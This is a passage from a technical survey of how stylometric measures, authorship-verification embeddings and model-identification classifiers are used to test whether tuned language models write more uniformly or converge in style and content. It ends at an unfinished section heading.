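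Nieth and colleagues calculated the variance between texts using Biber's 67 features. They standardised the features separately for each register, so every feature has a variance of 1 in the human corpus, and these variances add up to about 67 for human texts. The models' totals were generally lower in four registers and higher in conversation. The exceptions were Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which varied about as much as people did in academic writing.

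The high figure for conversation may partly come from the standardisation. People seldom use nominalisations when they chat, so the human standard deviation for them is probably tiny, and a model that uses a few in some conversations and none in others would add a lot to the total. All the models' conversations were also less involved than real ones, so the wide spread may mean that the models often missed the register rather than that they had many convincing ways of talking.

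These results do measure spread, on texts of equal length and with the models' full probabilities. But Nieth and colleagues left out base models because those models tend not to follow instructions. The lower variance in four registers is therefore consistent with stylistic collapse but can't show that tuning caused it. The study also compares the spread of one model's texts with the spread of texts by many people.

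A comparison between a tuned model and its own base also needs to account for differences in the amount of text. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) compared eight such pairs from the Llama and Gemma families by having each model take over one speaker's turns in everyday conversations. Eberstadt broke each turn into grammar rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", and counted how many rules from the other speaker's last turn appeared in the reply.

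After tuning, the odds that a reply reused a given rule were 1.56 times as high. Tuned models also shared more rules with turns from unrelated conversations. A reply with more grammatical structure has more chances to overlap with any turn, so this may not mean that the models rely on a common stock of constructions. When Eberstadt held the number of different rules in the reply constant, the odds fell to 0.60 times those of the base models. The study measured overlap with people's turns, so it doesn't show whether a model's own replies became more alike. Testing that would also require controlling for the number of different rules.

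Some repetitive grammar comes from pretraining. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for templates, recurring sequences of parts of speech such as adjective, noun, preposition, noun. Models repeated them more than people did. Of the templates in the models' texts, 76% also occurred in the pretraining data, compared with 35% of those in human texts, and later tuning did not overwrite them. A tuned model may therefore inherit much of its repetitive grammar from its base model.

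## Using authorship-verification models and style embeddings

Function-word lists and grammatical profiles only measure habits that a researcher thought to count. A neural network can instead learn from examples which habits distinguish authors. Researchers give it a huge number of texts labelled by author and train it to produce similar style embeddings for texts by the same person. The similarity of two embeddings then serves as a verification score. The higher the score, the more likely it is that one person wrote both texts.

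Embeddings can pick up combinations of writing habits that nobody has named. But a researcher can't trace a low score to particular words, as they can with Burrows' Delta, or be sure that the network learned style rather than subject matter.

### Contrastive training

Many recent studies use a model called LUAR, which Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*. They trained it by repeating these steps:

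1. Pick 128 authors at random and take two collections of short texts by each, which makes 256 collections.
2. Cut a random excerpt of 32 tokens from each of up to 16 texts in a collection.
3. Have the network combine the excerpts into one list of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between each collection and the other 255.
5. Adjust the network so that collections by the same author become more similar and collections by different authors less similar.

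This is contrastive training. If a collection has similarity $s_+$ to its partner by the same author and $s_k$ to each of the 254 collections by other people, the network learns to raise

$$p = \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant, here 0.01. One can read $p$ as the probability of picking the right partner out of a line-up of 255. If the partner's similarity is 0.80 and everyone else's is 0.75, $p$ is 0.37. If the others fall to 0.70, $p$ is 0.99.

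This formula depends only on the differences between similarities, so a similarity of 0.75 can't be interpreted without knowing the typical similarity between pairs of human texts. The procedure also doesn't restrict the network to features of style. If someone writes only about carp fishing, the word "carp" identifies them very well, and the network can use it.

### Three ways to keep topic out

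LUAR relies on varied training data to make topic an unreliable clue to authorship. It was trained on comments from a million Reddit users, who discuss many subjects and had each written at least 100 comments. This worked fairly well on Amazon reviews, which the model had never seen. It listed the right author among its top eight candidates 69% of the time, compared with 83% for a version trained on Amazon reviews. But the Amazon version found the right Reddit author only 24% of the time. Rivera Soto and colleagues concluded that such models do not in general capture universal features of authorship.

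Anna Wegmann and colleagues deliberately made topic a misleading cue to authorship in their training examples, which *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) describes. Each example has three Reddit comments. One person wrote two of them, in different conversations, and someone else wrote the third, in the same conversation as one of the first two. If that conversation is about bicycle brakes, a network that matches comments by topic will wrongly attribute the two comments about brakes to the same author.

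StyleDistance, by Patel and colleagues, uses examples written by a language model. Some match in style but differ in subject, and others match in subject but differ in style.

| | LUAR | Wegmann's embedding | StyleDistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts | Comments by a million Reddit users | Comments from 100 Reddit forums | Synthetic texts, plus real ones in the standard version |
| Pulled together | Any texts by one author | One author's comments in different conversations | Same style, different subject |
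| Pushed apart | Any texts by different authors | Different authors' comments in one conversation | Same subject, different style |

*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) tests how much a LUAR-type model needs content words by retraining one on text with every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb masked, which hid nearly half of the tokens. The retrained model was usually only slightly worse at finding authors in ordinary text, and in some cases it was better. Style alone can therefore support most of the performance. A model with access to topic may still use it, however, and according to the paper, some topic information probably remains even in the masked text.

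### AUC and the STEB benchmark

Researchers usually report a verifier's performance as its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a random pair of texts by the same author scores higher than a random pair by different authors. Suppose three same-author pairs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and three different-author pairs score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The same-author pair scores higher in seven of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect verifier has an AUC of 1.

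AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It would stay the same if every score in the example dropped by 0.3, or if the scores were squeezed into the range from 0.90 to 0.91 in the same order. AUC can therefore be high even when the scores vary very little.

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets and found that none was best overall. Two of its three authors had helped create LUAR or Wegmann's embedding. The table gives some of the scores out of 100, and the verification scores are AUCs.

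| | LUAR | Wegmann's embedding | StyleDistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an author's other texts in a large collection | 76–78 | 46 | 50 |
| Verification when topic helps | 87 | 79 | 76 |
| Verification when topic cannot help | 61 | 66 | 62 |
| Following style when topic points elsewhere | 11 | 32 | 44 |

In the simplest version of the last test, the model has to match a text with another in the same style rather than one on the same subject. LUAR nearly always chose the one on the same subject. StyleDistance did best, but its training data included two of the eleven datasets in this test. Without them, its lead over Wegmann's embedding shrinks to about 2 points.

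In a study of stylistic collapse, a fall in spread on LUAR alone could therefore reflect a narrower choice of subjects. A fall that also appears with Wegmann's embedding and StyleDistance is more likely to reflect a narrower style. All the embeddings in the table are fairly weak without topic cues, with no AUC above 0.66, but the test uses short passages, and longer samples should give better results.

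### Turning a verification score into a measure of spread

The counterpart of mean pairwise Delta is the average similarity $\bar{s}$ over all pairs of a model's texts. To calibrate it, the analyst needs two human reference points from the same genre: the average similarity of texts by one person, $s_{\text{same}}$, and by different people, $s_{\text{diff}}$. The position of the model between them is

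$$R = \frac{s_{\text{same}} - \bar{s}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

An $R$ of 0 means that the model's texts are as alike as one person's, and 1 means that they differ as much as texts by different people. If a collection contains equal numbers of texts by $k$ people, a fraction $1/k$ of random pairs share an author, so $R = 1 - 1/k$. Solving for $k$, an analyst can describe a model as equivalent to $1/(1-R)$ human authors.

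The product reviews in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* give realistic reference points. With LUAR, the average similarity was 0.803 between reviews by the same person and 0.629 between reviews by different people. If a base model's reviews averaged 0.67 and its tuned version's averaged 0.78, $R$ would be 0.76 for the base model and 0.13 for the tuned one, equivalent to about 4.2 and 1.2 authors. Like other averages over pairs, this measure is much less informative about large numbers of authors.

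Some studies have already used average scores in this way, though without the conversion. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write wedding vows, apologies and other personal texts, some alone and some by editing a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini. Measured with LUAR, texts from different participants were most alike as unedited drafts, less alike after editing and least alike when people wrote alone. Comparing the drafts with the unassisted texts has the usual flaw that a single model wrote all the drafts, while many people wrote the unassisted texts. The comparison between edited and unassisted texts avoids this flaw because the same 81 people produced both, so it is good evidence that starting from a model's draft makes a group's writing more uniform.

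LUAR's measurements correlated only weakly (0.24) with the writers' own impressions. The writers felt the edited texts represented their style as well as the unassisted ones did, even though LUAR placed the edited texts closer to the model's drafts. The writers may have missed real traces of the model, or LUAR may measure features they don't care about.

*Be Sure to Use the Same Writing Style* (2025) comes closer to comparing base and tuned models. Its verifier is a simple statistical model of character sequences, function words and parts of speech, trained only on human-written fan fiction. The researchers prompted four language models with fan fiction snippets and averaged the verifier's scores for pairs of stories generated from different authors' snippets. Stories by GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT scored high, which suggests one uniform style. They often contained phrases such as "can't help but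 wonder". GPT-2's stories were less alike and stayed closer to the style of the snippets.

GPT-2 was the only base model of the four, so the pattern is consistent with stylistic collapse. But GPT-2 was also far older and smaller than the others, and the researchers used a different method to choose its words. Because it could handle only short prompts, they also built its stories from shorter pieces, each continuing a new human snippet. These more frequent samples of the human style could explain some of the difference.

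### PersonalBench

The most thorough use of LUAR on machine text so far is an August 2026 benchmark. Sawant (2026), in *PERSONALBENCH*, tested whether prompting can make a model write like a particular person. The people were 50 bloggers whose posts date from 1999 to 2004. Sawant took five posts by each, had a model summarise them in neutral language, and asked Qwen 3 32B to write a new post from each summary. It did this in four ways, which gives 1,000 texts:

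- With no information about the author.
- With five of the author's posts and an instruction to match their style.
- With a written profile of the author's style, which the model had drawn up from up to ten posts.
- With posts by the author, posts by three other people to avoid resembling, and figures such as average sentence length.

The neutral summaries were essential. An AI judge credited the blogger with 50% of the texts written without author information when the prompt contained the first sentence of the original post, compared with 22% when it contained a summary.

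Sawant first tested LUAR on the bloggers' real posts, using 2,500 pairs by the same person and 2,500 by different people. Comparing word frequencies gave an AUC of only 0.54. LUAR's AUC was 0.76 for single posts and 0.96 when each side of the comparison combined five posts, so the main results combine five texts. Combining texts also raises all the similarity scores. The average for two different people is 0.398 with one post and 0.626 with five, so scores based on different numbers of texts are not comparable.

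| | LUAR similarity to the author | Style traits present (AI judge) | Same author (AI judge) | Function-word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No author information | 0.484 | 38% | 22% | 0.741 |
| Five sample posts | 0.508 | 43% | 31% | 0.749 |
| Style profile | 0.502 | 54% | 29% | 0.761 |
| Samples and contrasts | 0.494 | 45% | 36% | 0.752 |
| The author's own posts | 0.756 | 43% | 30% | 0.742 |
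| Another person's posts | 0.626 | 39% | 7% | 0.695 |

On LUAR, every method scored below the level for two unrelated people. The methods' scores differed by at most 0.024, roughly the margin of error. Imitation had a small effect. The texts scored an average of 0.497 against the intended author and 0.459 against the wrong one, with an AUC of 0.632.

Qwen's texts had an average similarity to each other of 0.932 when they imitated the same blogger and 0.858 when they imitated different bloggers. Taken at face value, Qwen's imitations of 50 different people are more alike than one person's real posts, which averaged 0.756. This puts $R$ at −0.78.

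Yet LUAR distinguished pairs of generated texts with the same target author from pairs with different targets, with an AUC of 0.918. The two findings are consistent because AUC depends on how the similarity scores are ranked, not on how far apart they are. Sawant interprets the result as personalisation working within the model's own narrow range. Topic may explain part of it, because the summaries for each blogger all came from that blogger's posts. Calculating the AUC only for texts that Qwen wrote without author information would test this, since any AUC above chance would have to come from subject matter.

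The three kinds of metric were almost uncorrelated across the 1,000 texts. LUAR's correlation was 0.013 with the share of style traits and 0.026 with function-word similarity, and the correlation between the traits and function words was 0.067. Sawant concludes that the metrics measure different things, which is probably true of the AI judge. The judge found more of an author's traits in the texts written from a profile than in the author's real posts, presumably because a model had produced both the profile and the list of traits by the same kind of reading. It also listed largely different traits when run again on the same author.

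The low correlation between LUAR and the function-word measure is less informative, because single posts are short, all of the texts had similar LUAR scores, and noise in both measures pushes the correlation towards zero. The function-word measure also uses raw frequencies, unlike Burrows' Delta, so a few very common words dominate it.

Sawant repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with GLM-4 32B, using 10 authors and 150 texts. The scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.576, again below 0.626, although the choice of method mattered more.

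The results help separate Qwen's default voice from the range of styles it can produce when prompted. The texts written without author information represent its default voice on each subject, and the other methods were meant to move it away from that default. They barely did, which suggests that prompting can produce only a narrow range of styles, at least among those of ordinary bloggers. Asking for more extreme styles, such as legal prose or a child's diary, might reveal a wider range.

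PersonalBench does not include a base model, so it cannot show whether post-training narrowed the range of styles. If a base model given the same five sample posts produced texts with an average LUAR similarity of 0.65 to each other, and tuning raised this to 0.86, that would be strong evidence of collapse. If the base model's texts already averaged 0.86, the cause would have to be pretraining, the prompts or LUAR itself.

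### Do verifiers just register machine-written text?

LUAR and Wegmann's style embedding were trained on Reddit comments, almost all written by people. If such a model gives two machine-written texts a high similarity score, the score may reflect general signs of machine writing that any two chatbot texts share.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, found some evidence for this. They had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of real people, then applied six verification methods. The methods rejected most of the imitations, and elaborate prompts worked no better than a single sentence. Surprisingly, LUAR and a similar model called STAR rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. For emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher. If the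 models judged only whether the style matches, even a poor imitation should not be easier to reject than a stranger's email.

Zeng and Nini suggest that these models may be partly detecting AI text. The imitations were less repetitive than human writing, and each used a wider range of words. This is compatible with the small total vocabulary Alsadhan found in Claude's imitations of Whitman, since a model can use many different words in one poem and reuse them in the next. LambdaG, which uses only function words and grammar, was slightly worse at rejecting imitations than at rejecting real texts, so it seems less likely to be detecting machine writing.

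In STEB, LUAR scored 73 to 75 out of 100 and STAR scored 100 on machine text that people had altered to evade detectors, although neither had been trained for the task. But no style embedding scored above about 30 on ordinary AI-detection datasets.

This matters for stylistic collapse because tuned models seem to be easier to detect than base models. A signature that all of a model's texts share raises their similarity, as a shared deviation does with Cosine Delta. Suppose part of each unit-length embedding points in a common "machine-written" direction and the rest is unrelated from text to text. If the shared part has length 0.9, the average similarity is 0.9², or 0.81, and if it has length 0.5, the average is 0.25. A tuned model could look far more uniform than its base model for this reason alone.

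In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), an earlier paper on the same experiment, Sawant gives three reasons to think that LUAR does more than detect machine text. It can identify which author a generated text is imitating. It also distinguishes Qwen from GLM-4, with an average similarity of 0.918 among Qwen's texts, 0.839 among GLM-4's and 0.753 across the two. Its scores for GLM-4 also vary with the personalisation method.

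These three observations are good evidence that LUAR measures more than whether a text was written by a human or a machine, but they don't rule out a fixed penalty. If every comparison between a machine text and a human one scored 0.15 lower for reasons unrelated to the author, all three observations would still hold, and Qwen's imitations would move from just above the level for unrelated people to well below it. The format of the texts may add to the gap, since the original posts include lists of links and quoted poems, while Qwen was asked for two or three paragraphs.

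One way to estimate the effect on spread is to find the direction in the embedding space that separates human from machine text, remove it from every embedding, rescale the embeddings to length 1 and recompute the average similarities. The analyst should find this direction using texts by other models, because the average of the tested model's own texts also contains its distinctive style, and removing that would erase what is being studied. If the gap between base and tuned models remains, a general machine signature is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

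### Newer models and the problem of copying

The study of reviewers shows that commercial models can also be poor at imitating a person's style, like mid-sized open models such as Qwen 3 32B. It gave six commercial models three reviews by each of 100 people and asked them to imitate each person in a new review on another subject. LUAR distances average 0.197 between reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. The average distance from the target was 0.377 for Claude Opus, 0.449 for GPT 5.2 and 0.490 for Grok 4.1 Fast, so these imitations were about as far from the target as a stranger's review, or further.

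Gemini 3 Pro did much better, at 0.300, and 32.5% of its reviews were close enough to pass as the target's own. But it copied from the samples. Under each prompt, about 700 sentences in its reviews matched the samples exactly, compared with 58 matches between different reviews by the same people. Explicitly telling it not to copy made little difference. A model that copied from 100 people would also appear very versatile.

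The distances are of little use for judging how varied each model's writing is, and the study's maps are only weak evidence of it. On the map of all the reviews, GPT 5.2's reviews cover about as wide an area as the human ones, while those by Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek 3.2 form compact groups.

### AI judges as an alternative

Instead of using embeddings, a researcher could ask a language model whether two texts sound like the same person. Abbas compared the two approaches on 600 passages from the corpus by Reinhart and colleagues. Given the first half of a human text, each method had to pick the real continuation over one written by a language model. The embedding method picked the continuation whose Wegmann embedding was more similar to that of the first half.

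When GPT-4o had written the false continuation, the embedding was right 82% of the time and GPT-4o, acting as the judge, was right 68% of the time. Accuracy varied widely by genre. For transcripts of speech, the embedding was right every time and the judge 33% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. For fiction, the embedding was right 70% of the time and the judge 96%. For academic writing, the embedding was right 55% of the time and the judge 73%.

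A judge may notice things in a story that an embedding misses, but telling human from machine text is a different task from recognising an author. Rivera Soto and colleagues report that, on a small test of finding an author's other texts, LUAR ranked the right author first 83% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 59% of the time. Measuring stylistic spread also requires scores for thousands of pairs of texts, which embeddings provide with very little computation.

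### Checks before trusting the result

The embedding's 55% on academic writing could mean that GPT-4o continues academic prose faithfully, or that the embedding can't distinguish between academic authors. Only a test on human authors in the same genre, with texts matched to the models' in length and number, can show which. If a verifier's AUC on human authors is near 0.5, its results for models in that genre are uninformative. Baumler and colleagues chose LUAR because it was best at identifying their own participants. On the product reviews, LUAR reached an AUC of 0.96 and Wegmann's embedding 0.88.

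The human baseline also depends on when its texts were written. In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) tested verification on German fan fiction, reviews and forum posts from 2004 to 2025. Accuracy varied considerably between genres and fell by up to 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the time between two texts grew. One person's posts from ten years will therefore look more varied than their posts from one month. A model's texts usually come from a single version, so the fairest single-author baseline uses texts written close together in time.

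To control for topic, Kiefer and colleagues drew the two texts in each same-author pair from different stories, reviews of different works or different forum threads. For a language model, an analyst can similarly pair texts that it wrote for different prompts. Masking the content words is another option, but LUAR and similar networks were trained on ordinary text, which is why Zeng and Nini left their input unmasked. Comparing LUAR with embeddings designed to ignore topic is safer than masking.

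The last check is to repeat the analysis with surface features. In the reviewer study, a classifier using only counts of words and word pairs identified the source of each review, either human or one of the six models, with 86.7% accuracy. With LUAR embeddings it reached 86.5%, so the differences between sources can be detected without a neural network.

The most useful words were mostly contractions, and several, such as "don't" and "I've", appear twice in the list, probably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one. A typographical default like apostrophe style could also give all of a model's texts similar embeddings, so it is worth converting apostrophes, quotation marks and dashes to one form before any comparison.

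Surface features do not always agree with embeddings. In PersonalBench, Qwen's texts matched the bloggers' function words about as well as the bloggers' own posts did (0.741 to 0.761, against 0.742), but LUAR placed them further from the bloggers' posts than other people's posts. Function-word similarity differed by only 0.047 between same-author and different-author pairs of real posts, so it may have been too crude to detect the gap. Burrows' Delta on longer samples would be a better surface check, and for Olmo's checkpoints it could be compared with existing StyleDistance results.

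## Telling models apart and measuring whether they converge

A classifier can identify which model wrote a single answer with very high accuracy, even though readers complain that tuned models all sound the same. Both observations can be true because the classifier's accuracy depends on how much each model's writing varies as well as on how much the models differ from each other.

### A classifier that names the model

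Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They collected 11,000 texts from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 of each model's texts and tested it on the rest. The classifier was LLM2vec, a language model adapted to produce text embeddings, with an extra layer that picks the text's source from a fixed list of models. It read at most the first 512 tokens of each text.

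| Models to tell apart | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 97.1% |
| Tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | 25% | 96.3% |
| Base versions of the same four | 25% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base and tuned | 50% | 96.8% |
| Tuned Qwen2.5 in four sizes | 25% | 59.8% |

To find out what the classifier relied on, they altered the texts in several ways and trained it again each time.

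| | Five chat models | Four tuned models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words also shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Summarised by another model | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

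Most of the texts can still be identified after their words are shuffled, which destroys the grammar but keeps the word counts. Word choice alone is therefore enough to identify them. Some differences are in function words. Claude, for instance, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy for the chat and tuned models. GPT-4o often began with "Certainly", while Claude tended to refer back to the prompt with phrases like "based on the text".

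Asking the four tuned models for plain text without lists or bold type lowered the classifier's accuracy only to 91.4%, and limiting them to one paragraph of 100 words lowered it to 93.0%. The models therefore differ in more than length and layout. The classifier must also use what the responses say and how much detail they give, not just their style, because it still worked on paraphrases, which change most of the wording.

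Accuracy in the table is nine points higher for the tuned models than for their base versions, but this may not show that post-training makes models more distinctive, because Sun and colleagues used different prompts and sampling settings for the two groups. The tuned models answered requests from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, and always chose the most likely token. The base models continued passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a repetition penalty. The 96.8% for Qwen could largely reflect the difference between a chatbot's answer and the continuation of a web page.

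They also tested whether a classifier could recognise the sampling method from the tuned Llama model's answers. Accuracy never exceeded 59.6% for any pair of methods. With five temperatures from 0 to 1, accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. This suggests that temperature barely changes the model's typical style, but it is weak evidence about how much the style varies between answers. If style were a single number that followed a bell curve, and a higher temperature made its standard deviation 1.5 times as large without moving the average, even the best possible classifier would identify the temperature correctly only 60% of the time.

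### Accuracy depends on both distance and spread

Models can converge and still become easier to tell apart, as a simple example shows. Two models differ only in their average sentence length. Before tuning, model A averages 16 words and model B averages 18, and each model's texts vary around its average with a standard deviation of 2. The best classifier assigns texts below 17 words to A and the rest to B. It misclassifies a text by A if the text is more than half a standard deviation above A's average. This happens 31% of the time, so the classifier is right 69% of the time.

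After tuning, the averages are 16.5 and 17.5, and the standard deviation is 0.4. The distance between the averages has halved, but the cut-off is now 1.25 standard deviations from each average, so the classifier is right 89% of the time.

In general, if two models have the same spread $s$ and their averages are a distance $d$ apart, the best possible accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{2s}\right),$$

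where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its average. Only the ratio of distance to spread matters, so very different changes can produce the same accuracy.

| | Distance | Spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2 | 2 | 69% |
| Models converge, and each narrows even more | 1 | 0.4 | 89% |
| Each model narrows, distance unchanged | 2 | 0.8 | 89% |
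| Models move apart, spread unchanged | 5 | 2 | 89% |
| Distance and spread shrink equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 69% |

Attribution accuracy alone measures neither collapse nor convergence. In the last row, both have happened on a large scale, but accuracy hasn't changed.

Real classifiers combine many features, as Mosteller and Wallace did with the Federalist Papers. If two models' averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations on one feature, a classifier using only that feature picks the right model just 58% of the time, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. With 100 independent features like this, the best classifier would be right 98% of the time. Real features overlap, so the gain is smaller, but a program may still easily distinguish models that sound alike to a reader.

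Low accuracy is easier to interpret, because if a good classifier does little better than guessing, the two models' texts must overlap heavily. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing gives 50%). They then fine-tuned two copies of the Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and could tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. The example answers used in SFT seem to determine much of what makes a model recognisable. Neither result shows how varied each fine-tuned model's writing was.

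The obvious alternative to accuracy is the average distance between texts by different models, but spread affects this too. The average squared distance between a text by A and a text by B is

$$d^2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2.$$

In the example, this is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 before tuning. If each model's spread fell to 0.8 and the averages did not change, the sum would fall to 4 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 5.28. The models would appear to have converged a great deal, even though each had only become more repetitive.

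The solution is to subtract the average squared distance between two texts by the same model, which is $2s^2$ when the spreads are equal. The corrected distance is 12 − 8 = 4 before the change and 5.28 − 1.28 = 4 after it, which correctly indicates no convergence. The same subtraction works for cosine distances between embeddings scaled to length 1.

### Do models converge in content?

Most of the evidence that models are converging concerns the content of their answers. In the best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages, such as a request for a social media page's motto. They compared the answers using a general-purpose text embedding.

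Answers from the same model to the same request were very similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The study describes models at one point in time and doesn't compare base models with tuned ones, so it can't show whether models are converging over time or whether post-training is responsible for the similarity.

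A reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), confirms that this embedding measures mainly content. It used the embedding to compare answers to different requests. The average similarity was 0.111 when the same model wrote both answers and 0.109 when different models did. If the embedding captured a model's style, the first figure should be clearly higher. The embedding may still capture some style when two answers share a topic.

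Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the similarities look more striking than they are. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, so almost any two answers to the same request will seem close by comparison. Jiang and colleagues describe this figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

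Researchers need human answers to the same requests to tell whether the similarity between models' answers is unusual. When asked for a metaphor involving time, models chose a river in 90% of the answers that Schaeffer's team re-examined, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The team tried to crowdsource human answers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. A reliable baseline may require older human texts or supervised writing sessions.

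Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested whether models have become more alike over time. They gave 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 the same 100 open-ended requests and a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. They then measured embedding distances between models from different companies with similar release dates. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the creativity test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the open-ended requests. The trend was downward in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis with different selections of models.

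The fall could mean that the models' typical answers moved closer together, that each model became more repetitive, or both. Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so they can't subtract the within-model distance. In a later study of 18 models, the average embedding distance was 0.176 between answers by different models and 0.101 between answers by the same model. Subtracting leaves 0.075, so within-model variation accounted for more than half of the apparent distance between models.

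### Form separates while broad content converges

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is the best evidence so far on convergence in style. Qiu, Hu and colleagues measured content and form separately with 25 metrics, including embeddings, function words, vocabulary, punctuation, layout and whether an answer began or ended with a stock phrase. They removed instructions about style and format from the prompts and collected at least 30 usable answers from each model to each of 279 prompts. This design makes it possible to calculate the distances within and between models separately.

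Eight people first rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form, to check what embeddings measure. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with the meaning ratings and at only 0.140 with the form ratings, and the latter correlation was not statistically significant. Matching the answers sentence by sentence gave a higher correlation with the meaning ratings, 0.606.

To put all the metrics on one scale, they calculated a normalised similarity,

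$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}},$$

where the three distances are between random pairs of answers, answers by different models to the same prompt, and answers by the same model to the same prompt. A value of 1 means that answers by different models are as close as answers by one model. Embeddings scored 0.905, the profile of function-word types 0.704, stock openings 0.115 and stock closings 0.101. The study summarises this pattern as models saying similar things in different words.

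But $N$ also depends on how much the prompt affects a feature. Suppose a habit is unrelated to the prompt, and the distances are 0.10 within models, 0.11 between models and 0.11 between random pairs. $N$ is then 0, even though the models are almost the same. Embeddings tend to give a higher $N$ because answers to unrelated prompts are very far apart in topic. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for features that prompts hardly affect, and they also report the raw distances, which show clear differences in form too. The distance between function-word profiles was 0.036 between models and 0.018 within them. In 32% of pairs of answers by different models, only one answer used a stock opening, compared with 7% of pairs by the same model.

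To measure changes over time, they compared one release per year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five open model families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite). Within-model distances changed significantly on 22 metrics and fell on 17 of them. Between-model distances changed significantly on 21 metrics and rose on 14 of them.

| Feature | Mainly content or form | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
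|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | Content | −10% |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | Content | +10% |
| Function words per 100 words | Form | +30% |
| How common the words are | Form | +33% |
| Variety of vocabulary | Form | +78% |
| Stock openings | Form | +85% |
| Stock closings | Form | +169% |
| Use of lists | Form | −40% |

The embedding result agrees with the trend Patel and colleagues found, but the sentence-level result shows the opposite. Models seem to have become more alike in their broad themes but less alike in the specific points they make. Their form became more alike mainly in how they lay out an answer.

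Function words are the closest of these features to traditional stylometry. The average difference between two answers by the same model fell from 2.9 to 2.5 function words per 100 words, while the difference between two answers by different models rose from 4.0 to 5.2. Less variation within each model would by itself have reduced the second figure, so its rise is strong evidence that the models' averages moved apart. Each model became more uniform and more distinct from the others, and both changes would make the models easier for a classifier to identify.

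The trend may not hold for language models in general. Each year has only five models, so each model appears in four of the ten pairs, and one unusual release could change the yearly average considerably. The confidence intervals don't reflect this, because the researchers resampled prompts and not models. Most of the models are small (roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters), and their sizes vary from year to year. The metrics also cover whole answers of any length, so if newer models write longer answers, less sampling noise could explain part of the fall in within-model distances.

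Since all fifteen models are tuned, these changes can't be attributed to post-training. In these families, each model's own answers became more alike, but different models' styles mostly did not. This contradicts the simplest version of the complaint that chatbots sound more and more alike.

### Surface habits that change between versions

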